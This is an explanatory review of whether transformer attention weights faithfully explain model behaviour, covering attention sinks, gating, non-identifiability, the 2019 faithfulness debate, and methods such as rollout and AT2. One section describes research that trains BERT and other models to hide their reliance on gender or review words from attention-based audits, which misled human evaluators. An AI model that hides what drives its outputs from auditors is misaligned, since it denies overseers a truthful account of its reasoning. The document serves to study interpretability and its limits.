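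One head in the first layer of Gemma 7B attends sharply to the previous token if that token is an apostrophe. Otherwise, it attends to the marker that opens the text. The apostrophe has the longest value vector in the example and the opening marker has the shortest, so the head makes a large change when it attends to an apostrophe and almost none when it attends to the marker. Nearly every row in a table of this head's weights has a large number, but only the few rows that point to an apostrophe reflect any real transfer of information.

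Barbero and colleagues also changed one word in Gemma's input, such as "greatest" to "best", and tracked how far the change spread through the hidden states. It spread much further when they removed the opening marker, which also removed the sink. This fits their theory, but removing the marker may also have disrupted the model in other ways. In small models that they trained with a fixed opening marker, leaving it out raised the loss from 2.69 to 7.56. A model disrupted like this may well be more sensitive to changes for reasons that have little to do with mixing.

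If sinks protect against over-mixing, larger models and models trained on longer texts should have more of them. In models of about 120 million parameters, sinks were almost absent after training on texts of 128 tokens and became common with longer ones. Among the three sizes of Llama 3.1, the larger models also have more sinks. Here a head counts as a sink only if its average weight on the first token exceeds 0.8, so the percentages of sink heads can't be compared with those of Gu and colleagues.

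| Model | Attention heads | Heads with a sink |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1,024 | 46.0% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 5,120 | 73.5% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 16,128 | 78.3% |

The last figure is a share of heads, although Barbero and colleagues describe it in their introduction as the share of attention that goes to the first token. Comparing three models from one family can't separate the effect of size from the effects of everything else that changed between them. Whatever the cause, nearly four in five heads in the largest model put most of their weight on a token that usually reveals nothing about the text.

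### Removing sinks with a gate

A model needs no sink if its heads have another way to output nothing. Qiu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Gated Attention for Large Language Models*, tested one. If $Y$ is a head's output and $X$ the hidden state of the token that is attending, the gated output is

$$Y' = Y \odot \sigma(XW_\theta).$$

Here $W_\theta$ is a learned matrix, and the function $\sigma$ turns any number into one between 0 and 1. The symbol $\odot$ means that the model multiplies each entry of $Y$ by its own gate value. When the gate values are near 0, the head contributes almost nothing to the output, however its attention weights are distributed.

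In a model with 15 billion parameters, the gate cut the first token's average share of attention from 46.7% to 4.8%. In one layer, it fell from 83% to 4%. Most of the gates were nearly closed, and their average value was 0.116. In a variant whose gate values could not fall below 0.5, the first token kept 45.1% of the attention, so a gate removes the sink only if it can shut a head off. Sharing one gate across all heads in a layer was also less effective and left the first token with 30.1%.

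The gated model predicted text slightly better than the ungated one (a perplexity of 5.76 against 6.03) and scored two points higher on MMLU, a test of general knowledge. Qiu and colleagues also compared smaller models on long texts. At 32,000 tokens, a length they had been trained on, the gate made almost no difference. After the researchers stretched the limit to 128,000 tokens without further training, the gated model scored 58.8 on a long-text benchmark and the ungated one 31.7. A closed gate also stops a head from mixing tokens, so these results don't refute Barbero and colleagues, but they suggest that sinks are only one way to prevent mixing.

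Most of the researchers behind gated attention work for Alibaba's Qwen team. Outsiders can't tell how widely the industry has adopted gated attention, because the architectures of most closed models are secret. In an open model, anyone can check for sinks by measuring the average attention weight on the first token.

The gate makes attention patterns look cleaner but doesn't make the weights reliable. A head in a gated model may give a word a weight of 0.6 and then multiply the result by 0.02, so a reader needs the gate values as well as the attention weights. In ordinary models, people often drop the first token and rescale the rest of the row to sum to 1, which creates a similar problem. If one word holds 0.03 of the remaining 0.043 in the row of 1,000 tokens, rescaling gives it a weight of 0.70, even though the head contributed almost nothing.

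### Positions that hold more than one word

Charts of attention patterns usually label rows and columns with words, but only the first layer attends to vectors that represent single words. From the second layer on, each hidden state also contains information that earlier layers copied from other positions. Suppose that after the first layer, 40% of the information at position 2 is about word 2 and 60% is about word 1. If a head in the second layer gives position 2 a weight of 0.8, it draws 0.32 from word 2 and 0.48 from word 1. The chart would show strong attention to word 2, even though the head draws more from word 1.

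Induction heads depend on this kind of mixing because they match the current token against what an earlier head copied to a position, not against the word at that position.

Brunner, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *On Identifiability in Transformers*, estimated how much BERT mixes information between tokens. For each hidden state, they calculated how strongly it responds to a tiny change in each input token, then divided the response to the token at its own position by the total response to all tokens. The median share of a position's own token was 30.6% after the first layer, 14.4% after the sixth and 10.7% after the twelfth and last. The own token was always the largest contributor in the first three layers, but in the last two, another token contributed more at 30% of positions.

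Despite these figures, a hidden state can still identify its original word while carrying a lot of other information. The texts had 58 tokens on average, so an equal share would be under 2%, and the original token's 10.7% is about six times that. Most of the remaining influence came from nearby tokens, even in late layers. Brunner and colleagues also trained a linear map to recover the original token from the hidden state, and it was right for 93% of tokens in the last layer. However, it only had to pick the closest match from the same short text, which is much easier than picking from the whole vocabulary.

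How much a token contributes also depends on the measure. Kobayashi and colleagues object that gradients, which measure responses to tiny changes, ignore the size of the input vector, just as raw weights do. The 10.7% is therefore a measure of sensitivity, not the exact fraction of the hidden state that comes from the word. The safest reading of a large weight in a late layer is that the head used information stored at that position, which often concerns the word there and its neighbours. Researchers use methods such as attention rollout to try to trace that information back through the layers to the input.

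In models that write from left to right, the mixing goes only one way, and the first position never mixes at all.

### Different weights with the same output

A further problem affects even a single head in the first layer. Brunner and colleagues prove that in long texts, the head's output generally doesn't determine its attention weights uniquely. In their terms, the weights aren't identifiable.

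Take one row with $n$ positions. Let $a$ be its weights and let $V$ be the table of value vectors, each of length $d_v$, so that the head's output is $aV$. Now add a change $\delta$ to the weights. The new row gives the same output and is still a valid set of attention weights if

$$\delta V = 0, \qquad \sum_j \delta_j = 0, \qquad a_j + \delta_j \ge 0 \ \text{ for every } j.$$

The first condition gives $d_v$ equations, one for each entry of the output, and the second gives one more. A system of linear equations whose right-hand sides are all zero always has a nonzero solution if it has more unknowns than equations. The change $\delta$ has $n$ unknown entries, so a nonzero $\delta$ satisfies both conditions whenever $n > d_v + 1$. The third condition is easy to meet because a softmax makes every weight greater than zero. If $\delta$ would push some weight below zero, we can scale $\delta$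 down until it no longer does. Every smaller positive multiple also works, so there are infinitely many alternatives.

In BERT, $d_v$ is 64, so the result applies to texts of more than 65 tokens. In the 15-billion-parameter model of Qiu and colleagues, $d_v$ is 128, so the weights in a row with 2,048 positions could change in at least $2{,}048 - 129 = 1{,}919$ independent directions without affecting the output.

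The smallest example has three tokens and value vectors of length 1. Let the values be 0, 1 and 2:

| | First token | Second token | Third token | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original weights | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0.333 | 1 |
| Alternative 1 | 0.01 | 0.98 | 0.01 | 1 |
| Alternative 2 | 0.49 | 0.02 | 0.49 | 1 |

The head attends almost only to the second token under alternative 1 and nearly ignores it under alternative 2. The rest of the model receives the number 1 in both cases, so it can't respond to the difference.

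When nearly all the weight lies on one token, there is less room to change the weights without changing the output. If the first token above had a weight of 1, the output would be 0, and no other weights would give 0. A row with all its weight on one token has alternatives only if that token's value vector is a weighted average of the others, as the second token's is here. Sharp patterns, such as an induction head's when it has found its match, are therefore less prone to this problem than rows that spread their weight widely.

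Someone with white-box access can see which weights the model computed, but differences in the weights that leave the output unchanged can't help explain the answer. Brunner and colleagues therefore propose effective attention, which subtracts the part of each row of weights that has no influence on the output. It was identical to ordinary attention in texts of up to 64 tokens, and in longer texts the two agreed less as length increased. In BERT's middle layers, effective attention no longer showed the large peak on the separator, which supports the finding of Kobayashi and colleagues with a different method. However, effective weights can be negative, so they can't be read as shares of a total. *On Explaining with Attention Matrices* (2024) proposes a different correction, called efficient attention, whose weights stay positive and sum to 1.

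### Could the model have produced those other weights?

The proof allows any row of positive numbers that sum to 1, but a real head has to compute its weights from queries and keys. Bhardwaj, Majumder and colleagues point out in *More Identifiable yet Equally Performant Transformers for Text Classification* (2021) that this requirement rules out many of the alternatives.

In the three-token example, suppose queries and keys also have length 1, and the keys are 0, 1 and 2. A query $q$ then gives the scores 0, $q$ and $2q$, so each weight is $e^q$ times the one before it. Only equal weights then give an output of 1, so the head can't produce either alternative. If the keys are 0, 1 and 0 instead, the scores are 0, $q$ and 0. The first and third weights are then always equal, so the output is 1 for every query, and the head can produce both alternatives. Whether the weights are unique therefore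 depends on the keys as well as on the length of the text.

Bhardwaj and colleagues use rank to express the limit for a full attention pattern. The rank of a table is the largest number of rows that can be chosen from it so that none is a combination of the others. A table of scores computed from queries and keys of length $d_k$ has a rank of at most $d_k$. The scores that an alternative attention pattern would require are the logarithms of its weights, plus any constant for each row, since such a constant doesn't affect the weights. If every choice of constants gives a rank above $d_k$, no queries and keys of that length can produce the pattern.

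They tested this on a one-layer classifier of film reviews with $d_k = 64$. They took a set of reviews between 66 and 128 tokens long and, for each one, randomly constructed 1,000 alternative patterns that met the three conditions of the original proof. All of them required a rank above 64, so the head could not have produced any.

This is evidence that alternative weights are hard to find, but it does not prove that the weights are unique. Random sampling is unlikely to find the rare patterns with a low enough rank, just as randomly chosen keys would rarely come out as 0, 1 and 0. Bhardwaj and colleagues also prove that alternative scores with a permitted rank exist before the softmax, and they still describe attention weights as prone to be non-unique. The original proof therefore shows that a head's output alone does not determine its weights in a long text. It doesn't show that a trained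 head could easily have attended elsewhere. Other researchers have studied that question by swapping the weights in trained classifiers.

Designers can avoid the problem by giving value vectors at least as many entries as the text has tokens. Bhardwaj and colleagues did this for texts of up to 512 tokens by using value vectors of length 512 instead of 64 in each head. Accuracy on ten classification tasks did not fall overall, and on film reviews it rose from 80% to 88% with keys of length 64. But the weights were identifiable only up to about 380 tokens, because in longer texts some value vectors became combinations of others. This method also scales badly, since a model that reads 128,000 tokens would need value vectors with 128,000 entries in every head.

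## Do attention weights explain why a model gave its answer?

Suppose a classifier labels a film review negative and puts most of its attention weight on the word "waste". A reader will probably conclude that this word led to the label. That explanation is plausible, meaning that people find it convincing, but it is faithful only if the word actually produced the label. Researchers have disagreed since 2019 about whether attention weights give faithful explanations. Most of the early experiments used models much simpler than today's language models.

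Those models were mainly recurrent networks called LSTMs. An LSTM reads a text word by word, updating a hidden state, and a bidirectional one (a BiLSTM) also reads the text backwards. A single attention layer averages the hidden states, and a final layer turns the average into a label. Each text therefore has only one row of attention weights, so it is clear which weights to look at.

### Comparing the weights with other measures

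In *Attention is not Explanation*, Jain and Wallace (2019) reasoned that if attention weights faithfully explain a prediction, they should agree with other measures of each word's importance. They used the gradient, which measures how much the prediction responds to a tiny change in the word's input, and leave-one-out, which measures how far the prediction moves when the word is deleted.

They compared the rankings with Kendall's τ, which is the share of word pairs that the two measures rank in the same order minus the share they rank in opposite orders. Identical rankings give 1 and unrelated ones give about 0. If there are no ties, a τ of 0.4 means that 70% of pairs agree and 30% disagree. The ranges below cover the two classes of a task.

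| Task | BiLSTM, gradient | BiLSTM, leave-one-out | Word-by-word model, gradient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews (IMDB) | 0.37 | 0.30–0.31 | 0.65–0.66 |
| Hockey or baseball posts | 0.08–0.13 | 0.05–0.14 | 0.65–0.66 |
| Diabetes in patient records | 0.38–0.47 | 0.38–0.44 | 0.68 |
| Questions about CNN articles | 0.20 | 0.16 | 0.48 |

The last column comes from a simpler model that processes each word separately before averaging. Its weights agree with the gradient much better, probably because the hidden state at each position contains information only about that word. In a BiLSTM, the hidden state at "waste" also reflects the rest of the review, so a large weight there may not be due to the word itself.

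Long texts contain many irrelevant words, and ranking these in an arbitrary order could lower τ. The same noise should also have affected the agreement between the gradient and leave-one-out, but these two measures generally agreed with each other better than attention agreed with either, by more than 0.2 on average. Jain and Wallace acknowledge that neither measure is a ground truth.

### Swapping in other weights

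In a second experiment, Jain and Wallace changed the attention weights of trained BiLSTMs but kept the hidden states fixed. They first shuffled each text's weights among its words 100 times. For one negative review in which "waste" had a high weight, the median change in the predicted probability was only 0.006. They then searched for weights that differed as much as possible from the originals while changing the prediction by no more than 0.01 (0.05 for question answering). For many texts, they found very different weights that met this limit. In the same review, the alternative weights were high for "was" instead of "waste", but the two words can't both be mainly responsible for the prediction.

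The diabetes task was a partial exception. When the model detected diabetes, changing the weights often changed the answer, perhaps because a few words in the record clearly indicated the diagnosis.

Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, accepted the results on correlation but objected to the swapped weights because no trained model had produced them. Jain and Wallace had searched for new weights separately for each text, bypassing the part of the model that computes them. Wiegreffe and Pinter also pointed out that a two-class classifier reduces an average review of 179 words to a single number, so different sets of attention weights are bound to give the same output.

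Wiegreffe and Pinter first tested whether the tasks required attention by setting all the weights equal. On one set of news articles, the F1 score (a measure of accuracy between 0 and 1) fell only from 0.964 to 0.960. On the diabetes task it fell from 0.775 to 0.706. They dropped the two news tasks because, if equal weights work just as well, shuffling the weights reveals little about whether attention can explain a model that uses it.

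They then trained a complete second model to imitate the first model's predictions with different attention weights. For each text, training minimised

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathrm{TVD}(\hat y_a, \hat y_b) - \lambda\,\mathrm{KL}(\alpha_a \,\|\, \alpha_b).$$

The first term is the distance between the two models' predictions, and the second rewards distance between their attention weights. A larger $\lambda$ puts more emphasis on the second term. Like ordinary models, these models must compute their attention weights from the text with one set of parameters.

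Such models exist. One scored 0.906 on film reviews, about the same as the original's 0.902, while its weights differed from the original's by an average of 0.405, out of a maximum of about 0.69. But for a given change in predictions, the trained models' weights usually differed from the original's much less than the weights found by the text-by-text search did, so the weights can vary less freely than that search suggested.

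Another test used the weights to guide a simpler network that processes each word without its context. The table gives that network's F1 scores with weights from four sources.

| Source of the weights | Diabetes | Anaemia | Short film reviews (SST) | Long film reviews (IMDB) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All equal | 0.404 | 0.873 | 0.812 | 0.863 |
| Learned by the simple network | 0.699 | 0.920 | 0.817 | 0.888 |
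| Original LSTM | 0.753 | 0.931 | 0.824 | 0.905 |
| LSTM trained to differ | 0.503 | 0.932 | 0.592 | 0.700 |

The original weights clearly pick out words that are useful for the task, but they may not be faithful, since a word can be useful to the simple network even if the LSTM relied on others. The last row also supports Jain and Wallace's concern. The LSTM trained to produce different weights itself scored 0.905 on IMDB, yet its weights were a poor guide to which words were useful. A model can therefore be accurate while its weights highlight words that are of little use on their own.

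Part of the disagreement is about what counts as an explanation. Wiegreffe and Pinter argue that attention provides one possible explanation, so the existence of alternative attention weights doesn't refute it. Their argument works well if an explanation only has to be plausible. They agree that the alternative weights are a reason for caution for anyone who wants the one faithful account of how a model reached its answer.

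How easily a model can learn different weights also depends on its training and the task. *Staying True to Your Word* (2020) found that learning them was harder for recurrent models that had also learned to predict masked words. *Revisiting Attention Weights as Explanations from an Information Theoretic Perspective* (2022) reports that the method did not work for question answering or for judging whether one sentence follows from another.

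### Removing the highest weights

In *Is Attention Interpretable?*, Serrano and Smith (2019) tested whether attention weights identify the important inputs to the attention layer. This is a weaker requirement than identifying important words, since each input may also contain information from other words. They set chosen weights to zero, rescaled the rest to sum to 1 and checked whether the model's label changed. The tasks were to classify questions by topic and reviews by rating, with five or ten possible labels.

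Removing the item with the highest weight usually affected the output more than removing a random one, but in 84% to 90% of the texts, neither removal changed the label. In these models, the final attention layer averages whole sentences. Even though there are typically ten or fewer, removing one may not change the label because a text can contain several sentences that are each enough to identify its topic.

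Serrano and Smith ranked items by importance and removed them in that order until the model's label changed. A good ranking should need few removals. Ranking by attention usually needed fewer removals than a random order, but ranking by the gradient with respect to each attention weight did better. In 10 of the 16 models that mixed information between words before the attention layer, the gradient ranking needed fewer removals than the attention ranking for more than half of the test texts. In all 16, it needed fewer removals at least 1.6 times as often as it needed more.

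Attention did about as well as the gradient, or better, in models with no mixing before the attention layer. This fits Jain and Wallace's results for their word-by-word model. Serrano and Smith conclude that attention is a noisy indicator of importance, which seems a fairer summary of the early evidence than either of the opposing titles.

### Training a model to hide what it uses

Pruthi, Gupta and colleagues (2019), in *Learning to Deceive with Attention-Based Explanations*, trained models to keep attention away from chosen words while still using them. If $s$ is the total weight on those words, training adds the penalty

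$$-\lambda \log(1-s)$$

to the usual loss. With $\lambda = 1$, the penalty is 2.30 when the words hold 90% of the attention and 0.01 when they hold 1%. These models produce the misleading weights themselves, so Wiegreffe and Pinter's objection to the swapped weights doesn't apply.

One of the models was BERT, which predicts the label from the hidden state of a marker at the start of the text. An auditor might check all 144 heads for one that attends to the forbidden words, so in one variant Pruthi and colleagues penalised whichever head put the most weight on those words.

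| Task | Words to hide | Accuracy without these words | Accuracy before and after hiding | Highest attention before and after hiding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Physician or surgeon | Gender words | 95.0% | 97.2% → 97.4% | 99.7% → under 0.001% |
| Gender of a person | Pronouns | 72.8% | 100% → 99.8% | 99.7% → under 0.0001% |
| Sentiment of a review | The whole review | 50.4% | 90.8% → 90.2% | 96.2% → under 0.001% |

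In the sentiment task, each text combined a film review with an unrelated sentence from Wikipedia. After the manipulation, almost none of the marker's attention went to the review, although the review was the only part BERT could have used to predict the sentiment.

Pruthi and colleagues found two ways that models used pronouns despite giving them tiny attention weights. A BiLSTM moved the information to neighbouring positions, so it still identified the person's gender in over 99% of cases when they set the remaining weights on the pronouns to zero. A simpler model without recurrence couldn't move information between positions, and its accuracy fell to about 50% in the same test. It had given the pronouns much longer vectors to make up for their tiny weights. Weighting attention by vector length would reveal the simpler model's use of the pronouns but not the BiLSTM's.

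The experiment shows that anyone who controls training can make attention useless as evidence in an audit, but not that ordinary training, which has no such penalty, has the same effect. Pruthi and colleagues leave open how much the attention weights of an unmanipulated model reveal.

### What people find convincing

Pruthi and colleagues also showed highlighted biographies to three graduate students and asked whether gender had influenced each prediction. All the models had relied on gender. The students suspected this for 66% of predictions when the highlights came from ordinary attention weights, but for none when they came from the manipulated weights. They still rated the manipulated highlights 2.67 out of 4 for capturing what drove the predictions, compared with 3.00 for the ordinary ones. Three people are a very small sample, but they almost always agreed.

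Weights from a model trained with Wiegreffe and Pinter's method also hid the influence of gender, but they scored only 1.00. They mostly fell on a single uninformative word, which the students did not find credible. The manipulated highlights deceived the students because those highlights still included sensible words such as "medicine".

Akula and Zhu (2022), in *Attention cannot be an Explanation*, ran a larger study with 180 participants. They tested heatmaps from five methods that estimate which parts of an image influenced a classifier. They call these heatmaps attention-based explanations, but they did not test attention weights. Participants who saw the heatmaps were not significantly better at predicting when the classifier would be right or wrong than participants who saw no explanation. Explanations that identified concepts such as stripes did help, as did explanations that showed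 how an image would have to change to get a different label. The study suggests that highlighting parts of an input may not help people much, even if the highlights are faithful, but it can't settle whether attention weights are faithful.

*ICE* (Basu and Chakraborty, 2026) compared the words that three language models highlighted with the words that people had marked as reasons. Overlap with the human choices had almost no correlation with faithfulness (below 0.04 in absolute value). With about 400 texts per model, the study could have missed a weak relationship, but it found no sign of a strong one. The results therefore don't support using human judgement of whether an explanation is plausible as a rough check on whether it is faithful.

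### A high weight can speak against the answer

Attention weights are never negative, so they can't show whether a word supports the answer or counts against it. For example, a classifier might read a restaurant review that calls the service "good" but the food "horrible garbage", label it negative with 80% confidence, and put its largest weight on "good". If deleting "good" raises the confidence to 88%, the word mattered, but it counted against the negative label.

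Liu, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking Attention-Model Explainability through Faithfulness Violation Test*, measured how often this happens. They take the input with the largest explanation weight $w$ (in absolute value), remove it and record the change in confidence:

$$\Delta C = \text{confidence before} - \text{confidence after}.$$

A violation occurs when $w \cdot \Delta C < 0$. In the restaurant example, $\Delta C$ is $0.80 - 0.88 = -0.08$ and the weight is positive, so this is a violation. The results are averages over three ways of removing an input, because each can disturb the model differently.

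| Explanation | Yelp reviews | News topics | Questions about images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention | 31% | 28% | 40% |
| Attention × sign of its gradient | 16% | 18% | 27% |
| Attention × size of its gradient | 15% | 7% | 25% |
| Attention × gradient | 2% | 3% | 6% |

Liu and colleagues attribute raw attention's high violation rate to its lack of a sign, but that can only be part of the reason. Multiplying by the size of the gradient adds no sign, yet it reduced violations at least as much as adding the sign alone. The size changes which input ranks highest, and it presumably favours inputs that affect the answer.

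Attention weights don't show whether an item counts for or against a label, which may also have put attention at a disadvantage in Serrano and Smith's removal test. Their gradient ranking started with items that supported the chosen label. Ranking by attention could remove an item that counted against the label, which would strengthen the decision.

### From one row of weights to hundreds of heads

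Much of this evidence comes from models with a single attention layer.

| Study | Models |
|---|---|
| Jain and Wallace | BiLSTM, convolutional and word-by-word models |
| Serrano and Smith | Recurrent, convolutional and word-by-word models |
| Wiegreffe and Pinter | BiLSTM |
| Pruthi and colleagues | Recurrent and word-by-word models, BERT |
| Liu and colleagues | LSTM and convolutional models, two transformers for images and text |

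The argument from mixing is stronger for transformers, which mix words again in every layer. Liu and colleagues found that the violation rate for attention × gradient was 14 percentage points higher in their transformers than in the simpler models. Adding layers to the simpler models increased violations for almost all methods, so depth may be part of the cause.

The swapping experiments apply less directly to transformers. Changing one head's weights may hardly affect the answer because backup heads compensate, so a small effect would be weak evidence that the original weights didn't matter. But only attention moves information between tokens in a transformer, so the model can't do without it altogether the way some LSTM classifiers could. An induction head, for example, could not single out the token to copy if its weights were all equal.

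Wiegreffe and Pinter's reply applies well to transformers, because a transformer's queries and keys also rule out many alternative attention patterns. But a model can still be trained to produce misleading attention weights despite this constraint, as the experiment on BERT shows.

Language models also have hundreds of heads, so getting a single score per word requires combining their attention weights, a problem the early studies did not face. *Surrogate Fidelity* (2026) compared three ways of doing this. The mean and the maximum over heads gave fairly similar scores ($r^2$ of about 0.67 to 0.96, where 1 would be a perfect linear relationship), but attention rollout, which follows attention through the layers, gave scores almost unrelated to either ($r^2$ of at most 0.054). The attention explanation of a language model's answer is therefore not well defined until someone specifies how they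 combined the weights.

### Tests on large language models

In recent tests on large language models, raw attention sometimes does nearly as well as other methods. *Learning to Attribute with Attention* (2025) reports that in an earlier experiment, averaging the weights over heads traced answers to passages in the prompt almost as well as an ablation-based method for some models, but not for others.

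Basu and Chakraborty compared attention with gradients in seven language models of up to 8 billion parameters. They kept the 20% of tokens that each method ranked highest, removed or replaced the rest, and measured how much of the original prediction remained. They repeated this with 50 random sets of the same size. A method's win rate is the share of random sets that it beats, so an uninformative method should score about 50%.

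In their example, a model gives "a gorgeous, witty, seductive movie" a positivity score of 0.78. An empty text scores 0.50, and "gorgeous seductive" alone scores 0.72. The two words therefore preserve $(0.72-0.50)/(0.78-0.50)$, or 79%, of the signal. If they beat 46 of the 50 random sets, the win rate is 92%.

Attention did better than the gradient on short film reviews, but the two were closer on long ones. When the researchers deleted all tokens except those the explanation selected, 18 of the 56 combinations of model, task and method scored below 50%, worse than randomly chosen words. Only four of the 18 used attention. The gradient often ranked function words at the start of a sentence highest and missed the words that mattered. This reverses the usual result from 2019, but it applies to only one type of gradient method.

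The comparison also depends on what happens to the other tokens. For Llama-3.2 on a task about whether one sentence follows from another, the win rates were:

| Treatment of the other tokens | Attention | Gradient |
|---|---|---|
| Deleted | 86.4% | 83.7% |
| Replaced with tokens from other texts | 42.6% | 83.4% |

Attention did slightly better than random words under one treatment and worse under the other. Deleting words leaves a fragment unlike normal text, while replacing them may add misleading words, so neither result is clearly right. For Qwen 2.5 on the same task, attention scored about 77% under both treatments, which is much stronger evidence that its weights identified useful words.

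Scoring rules can also favour one method over another. *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* (Huang and Chan, 2026) examines tests that keep each token with a probability equal to its importance score. In a 100-token text, a method with an average score of 0.5 keeps about 50 tokens, while one with an average of 0.2 keeps about 20. The first may do better simply because the model receives more text. Raw attention weights sum to 1, so without rescaling they would keep about one token.

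Huang and Chan corrected this by raising each method's scores to a power chosen so that all methods keep the same expected number of tokens. They then compared methods, including raw last-layer attention, on Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B. No method was consistently best when the test kept the important tokens. When the test removed them, a method that combines attention with gradients did well. This second result agrees with the survey *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026), which concludes that such combinations generally do better than attention alone.

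*Surrogate Fidelity* provides a different kind of evidence against raw attention. It tested whether open models can be used to explain closed models' answers. Average attention scores agreed closely between models ($r^2$ from 0.75 to 0.98), but the effects of removing parts of the input did not. If two models attend to the same words but depend on different ones, their shared attention scores can't accurately show what both models depend on.

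## How can a reading of attention be tested or improved?

Attention weights leave out the value vectors, the mixing in earlier layers and everything that happens after the attention step. Several methods start from the weights and add some of this back. The one that needs the least computation only multiplies tables of weights together. Others use gradients, learn from experiments that hide parts of the text, or block attention and measure what changes.

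### Attention rollout

Abnar and Zuidema (2020), in *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers*, proposed attention rollout, a way to trace attention back to the input tokens. It treats each weight as the share of information that one position passes to another. It multiplies the shares along each path from an input token to the position of interest, then adds up the products.

A position also keeps its own hidden state, because each layer adds the attention output to it. Rollout assumes that the two parts count equally. If $\bar A_l$ is the average of all the attention patterns in layer $l$, and $I$ is a table with 1 on the diagonal and 0 elsewhere, then

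$$\hat A_l = 0.5\,\bar A_l + 0.5\,I, \qquad R = \hat A_L \cdots \hat A_2\,\hat A_1.$$

Row $i$ of $R$ divides position $i$ among the input tokens. Take a model with two layers and a text with three tokens:

| Row | Average attention weights | With the position's own state |
|---|---|---|
| Layer 1, first token | 1, 0, 0 | 1, 0, 0 |
| Layer 1, second token | 0.8, 0.2, 0 | 0.4, 0.6, 0 |
| Layer 1, third token | 0.6, 0.2, 0.2 | 0.3, 0.1, 0.6 |
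| Layer 2, third token | 0.2, 0.6, 0.2 | 0.1, 0.3, 0.6 |

In layer 2, the third token draws on the three positions in the proportions 0.1, 0.3 and 0.6, so its rollout is

$$0.1\,(1, 0, 0) + 0.3\,(0.4, 0.6, 0) + 0.6\,(0.3, 0.1, 0.6) = (0.40,\ 0.24,\ 0.36).$$

The second layer puts most of its attention weight on the second token, but rollout ranks that token last because positions 2 and 3 already hold much information about the first token by that layer.

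Abnar and Zuidema tested rollout on a six-layer encoder that predicts whether a missing verb should be singular or plural. They replaced each input token in turn with a marker for an unknown word and measured the effect on the prediction. In the last layer, raw attention had a rank correlation of 0.29 with these effects, while rollout reached 0.71. However, raw attention in the first layer reached 0.69, so much of the gain comes from avoiding the late layers. On a version of BERT trained to judge sentiment, raw attention and rollout both correlated very weakly with gradients (0.09 and 0.13).

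They also proposed attention flow, which treats the weights as the capacities of pipes and computes how much could flow from each input token. In the verb test it did about as well as rollout (0.70), but the computation it needs grows with the fourth power of the text's length.

Rollout still doesn't account for value vectors. Suppose the first token in the example is an attention sink whose value vector is zero in both layers. Every path from it to the third position includes an attention step that reads position 1, so the token contributes nothing, but rollout still gives it 0.40. The method also skips the feed-forward steps, treats all heads as equally important, and fixes the share of a position's own state at one half. *Interior interpretability with attention rollout* (2026) therefore describes it as a measure of how attention spreads information, not of how the hidden states develop.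 *Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection* (2026) points out that rollout gives the same result whichever answer one wants to explain.

Rollout has a further bias in language models that write from left to right. Even if every row in the example spread its weight evenly over the tokens available to it, the third token's rollout would give 0.32 to the first token and 0.24 to the second, because more positions can attend to the first. Abnar and Zuidema recommend correcting for this before using rollout on such models.

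### Adding the direction of the effect

Gradient-weighted attention multiplies each attention weight by the gradient of the answer's score with respect to that weight. The gradient measures how much the score would rise or fall if the weight increased slightly.

This one step also brings in the value vector. A head's output for token $i$ is $\sum_j \alpha_{ij} f(x_j)$, where $f(x_j)$ is the value vector after the layer's output matrix. If $g_i$ is the gradient of the score with respect to that output, the product is

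$$\alpha_{ij}\,\frac{\partial\,\text{score}}{\partial \alpha_{ij}} = \alpha_{ij}\;\bigl(g_i \cdot f(x_j)\bigr).$$

The dot product is close to zero if the vector is very short or if the rest of the model hardly responds to its direction. It is negative if the vector pushes against the answer. Value-weighted attention, by comparison, uses only the length. With invented numbers for a restaurant review that a model labels negative:

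| Token | Attention weight | Gradient | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opening marker | 0.50 | 0.02 | 0.01 |
| "good" | 0.30 | −0.80 | −0.24 |
| "horrible" | 0.20 | 2.00 | 0.40 |

The token with the smallest weight supports the label most. This is consistent with Liu and colleagues' faithfulness violation test, in which attention × gradient had far fewer violations than raw attention.

The products still have to be combined across heads and layers. *GMAR* (2025), a method for transformers that classify images, keeps rollout but uses gradients to weight each head.

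A gradient describes only the effect of a tiny change. If either of two sentences is enough to produce the answer, slightly less attention to one may change nothing, so the product can be near zero for both even though the model needs one of them. Computing gradients also requires a backward pass from the output through the whole model, which takes more time and memory than producing the answer.

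### Learning which heads to trust

*Learning to Attribute with Attention* takes another route. Its method, AT2, gives each attention head one coefficient and fits these coefficients to the results of experiments that hide parts of the text. The score of a source $s$, such as a sentence in the prompt, is

$$\tau(s) = \sum_h \theta_h\, a_h(s),$$

where $a_h(s)$ is the attention that head $h$ pays to the source while the model writes its answer, and $\theta_h$ is the head's coefficient. A plain average of the heads is the special case in which all coefficients are equal. Here is how much the coefficients can change, with two heads whose coefficients are 2.0 and 0.1:

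| | Head 1 | Head 2 | Plain average | Learned score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence A | 0.05 | 0.70 | 0.375 | 0.17 |
| Sentence B | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0.250 | 0.81 |

To fit the coefficients, the researchers took 2,000 example prompts and the model's responses to them. For each example, they hid a random selection of about half the input tokens and recorded how probable the original response remained, repeating this 32 times. They then trained the coefficients so that the resulting scores, summed over the visible tokens, would correlate with that probability. This takes about 64,000 forward passes (runs of the model on a text), but only once per model.

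One test question asks for the shortest field goal a kicker made in an American football game. In Phi-3.5-mini, one head attends strongly to "27", "21" and "25", the distances of his three field goals, while other heads attend to apparently unrelated words. The plain average across heads gives its highest score to a seemingly arbitrary token, whereas AT2 picks out tokens related to the answer.

The researchers compared AT2 with a removal method, which hides parts of the text anew for each response and fits a score for each source. They measured how much the response's probability fell when the five highest-scoring sources were removed, and how well the scores predicted the effect of hiding random sets of sources. On three models of up to 8 billion parameters, AT2 did about as well as the removal method, which needed at least 32 forward passes per response to match it. AT2 consistently beat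 gradients and plain averages of attention weights, including on Phi-3.5-mini, where the averages did poorly. AT2 coefficients fitted on general instructions worked nearly as well as those fitted on the task itself.

Once trained, AT2 takes less than half the time of a single forward pass, even when it must recompute attention weights that the optimised software didn't store. Training it takes as much computation as explaining 2,000 responses with 32 removals each, so it saves computation only for someone who wants to explain more responses than that.

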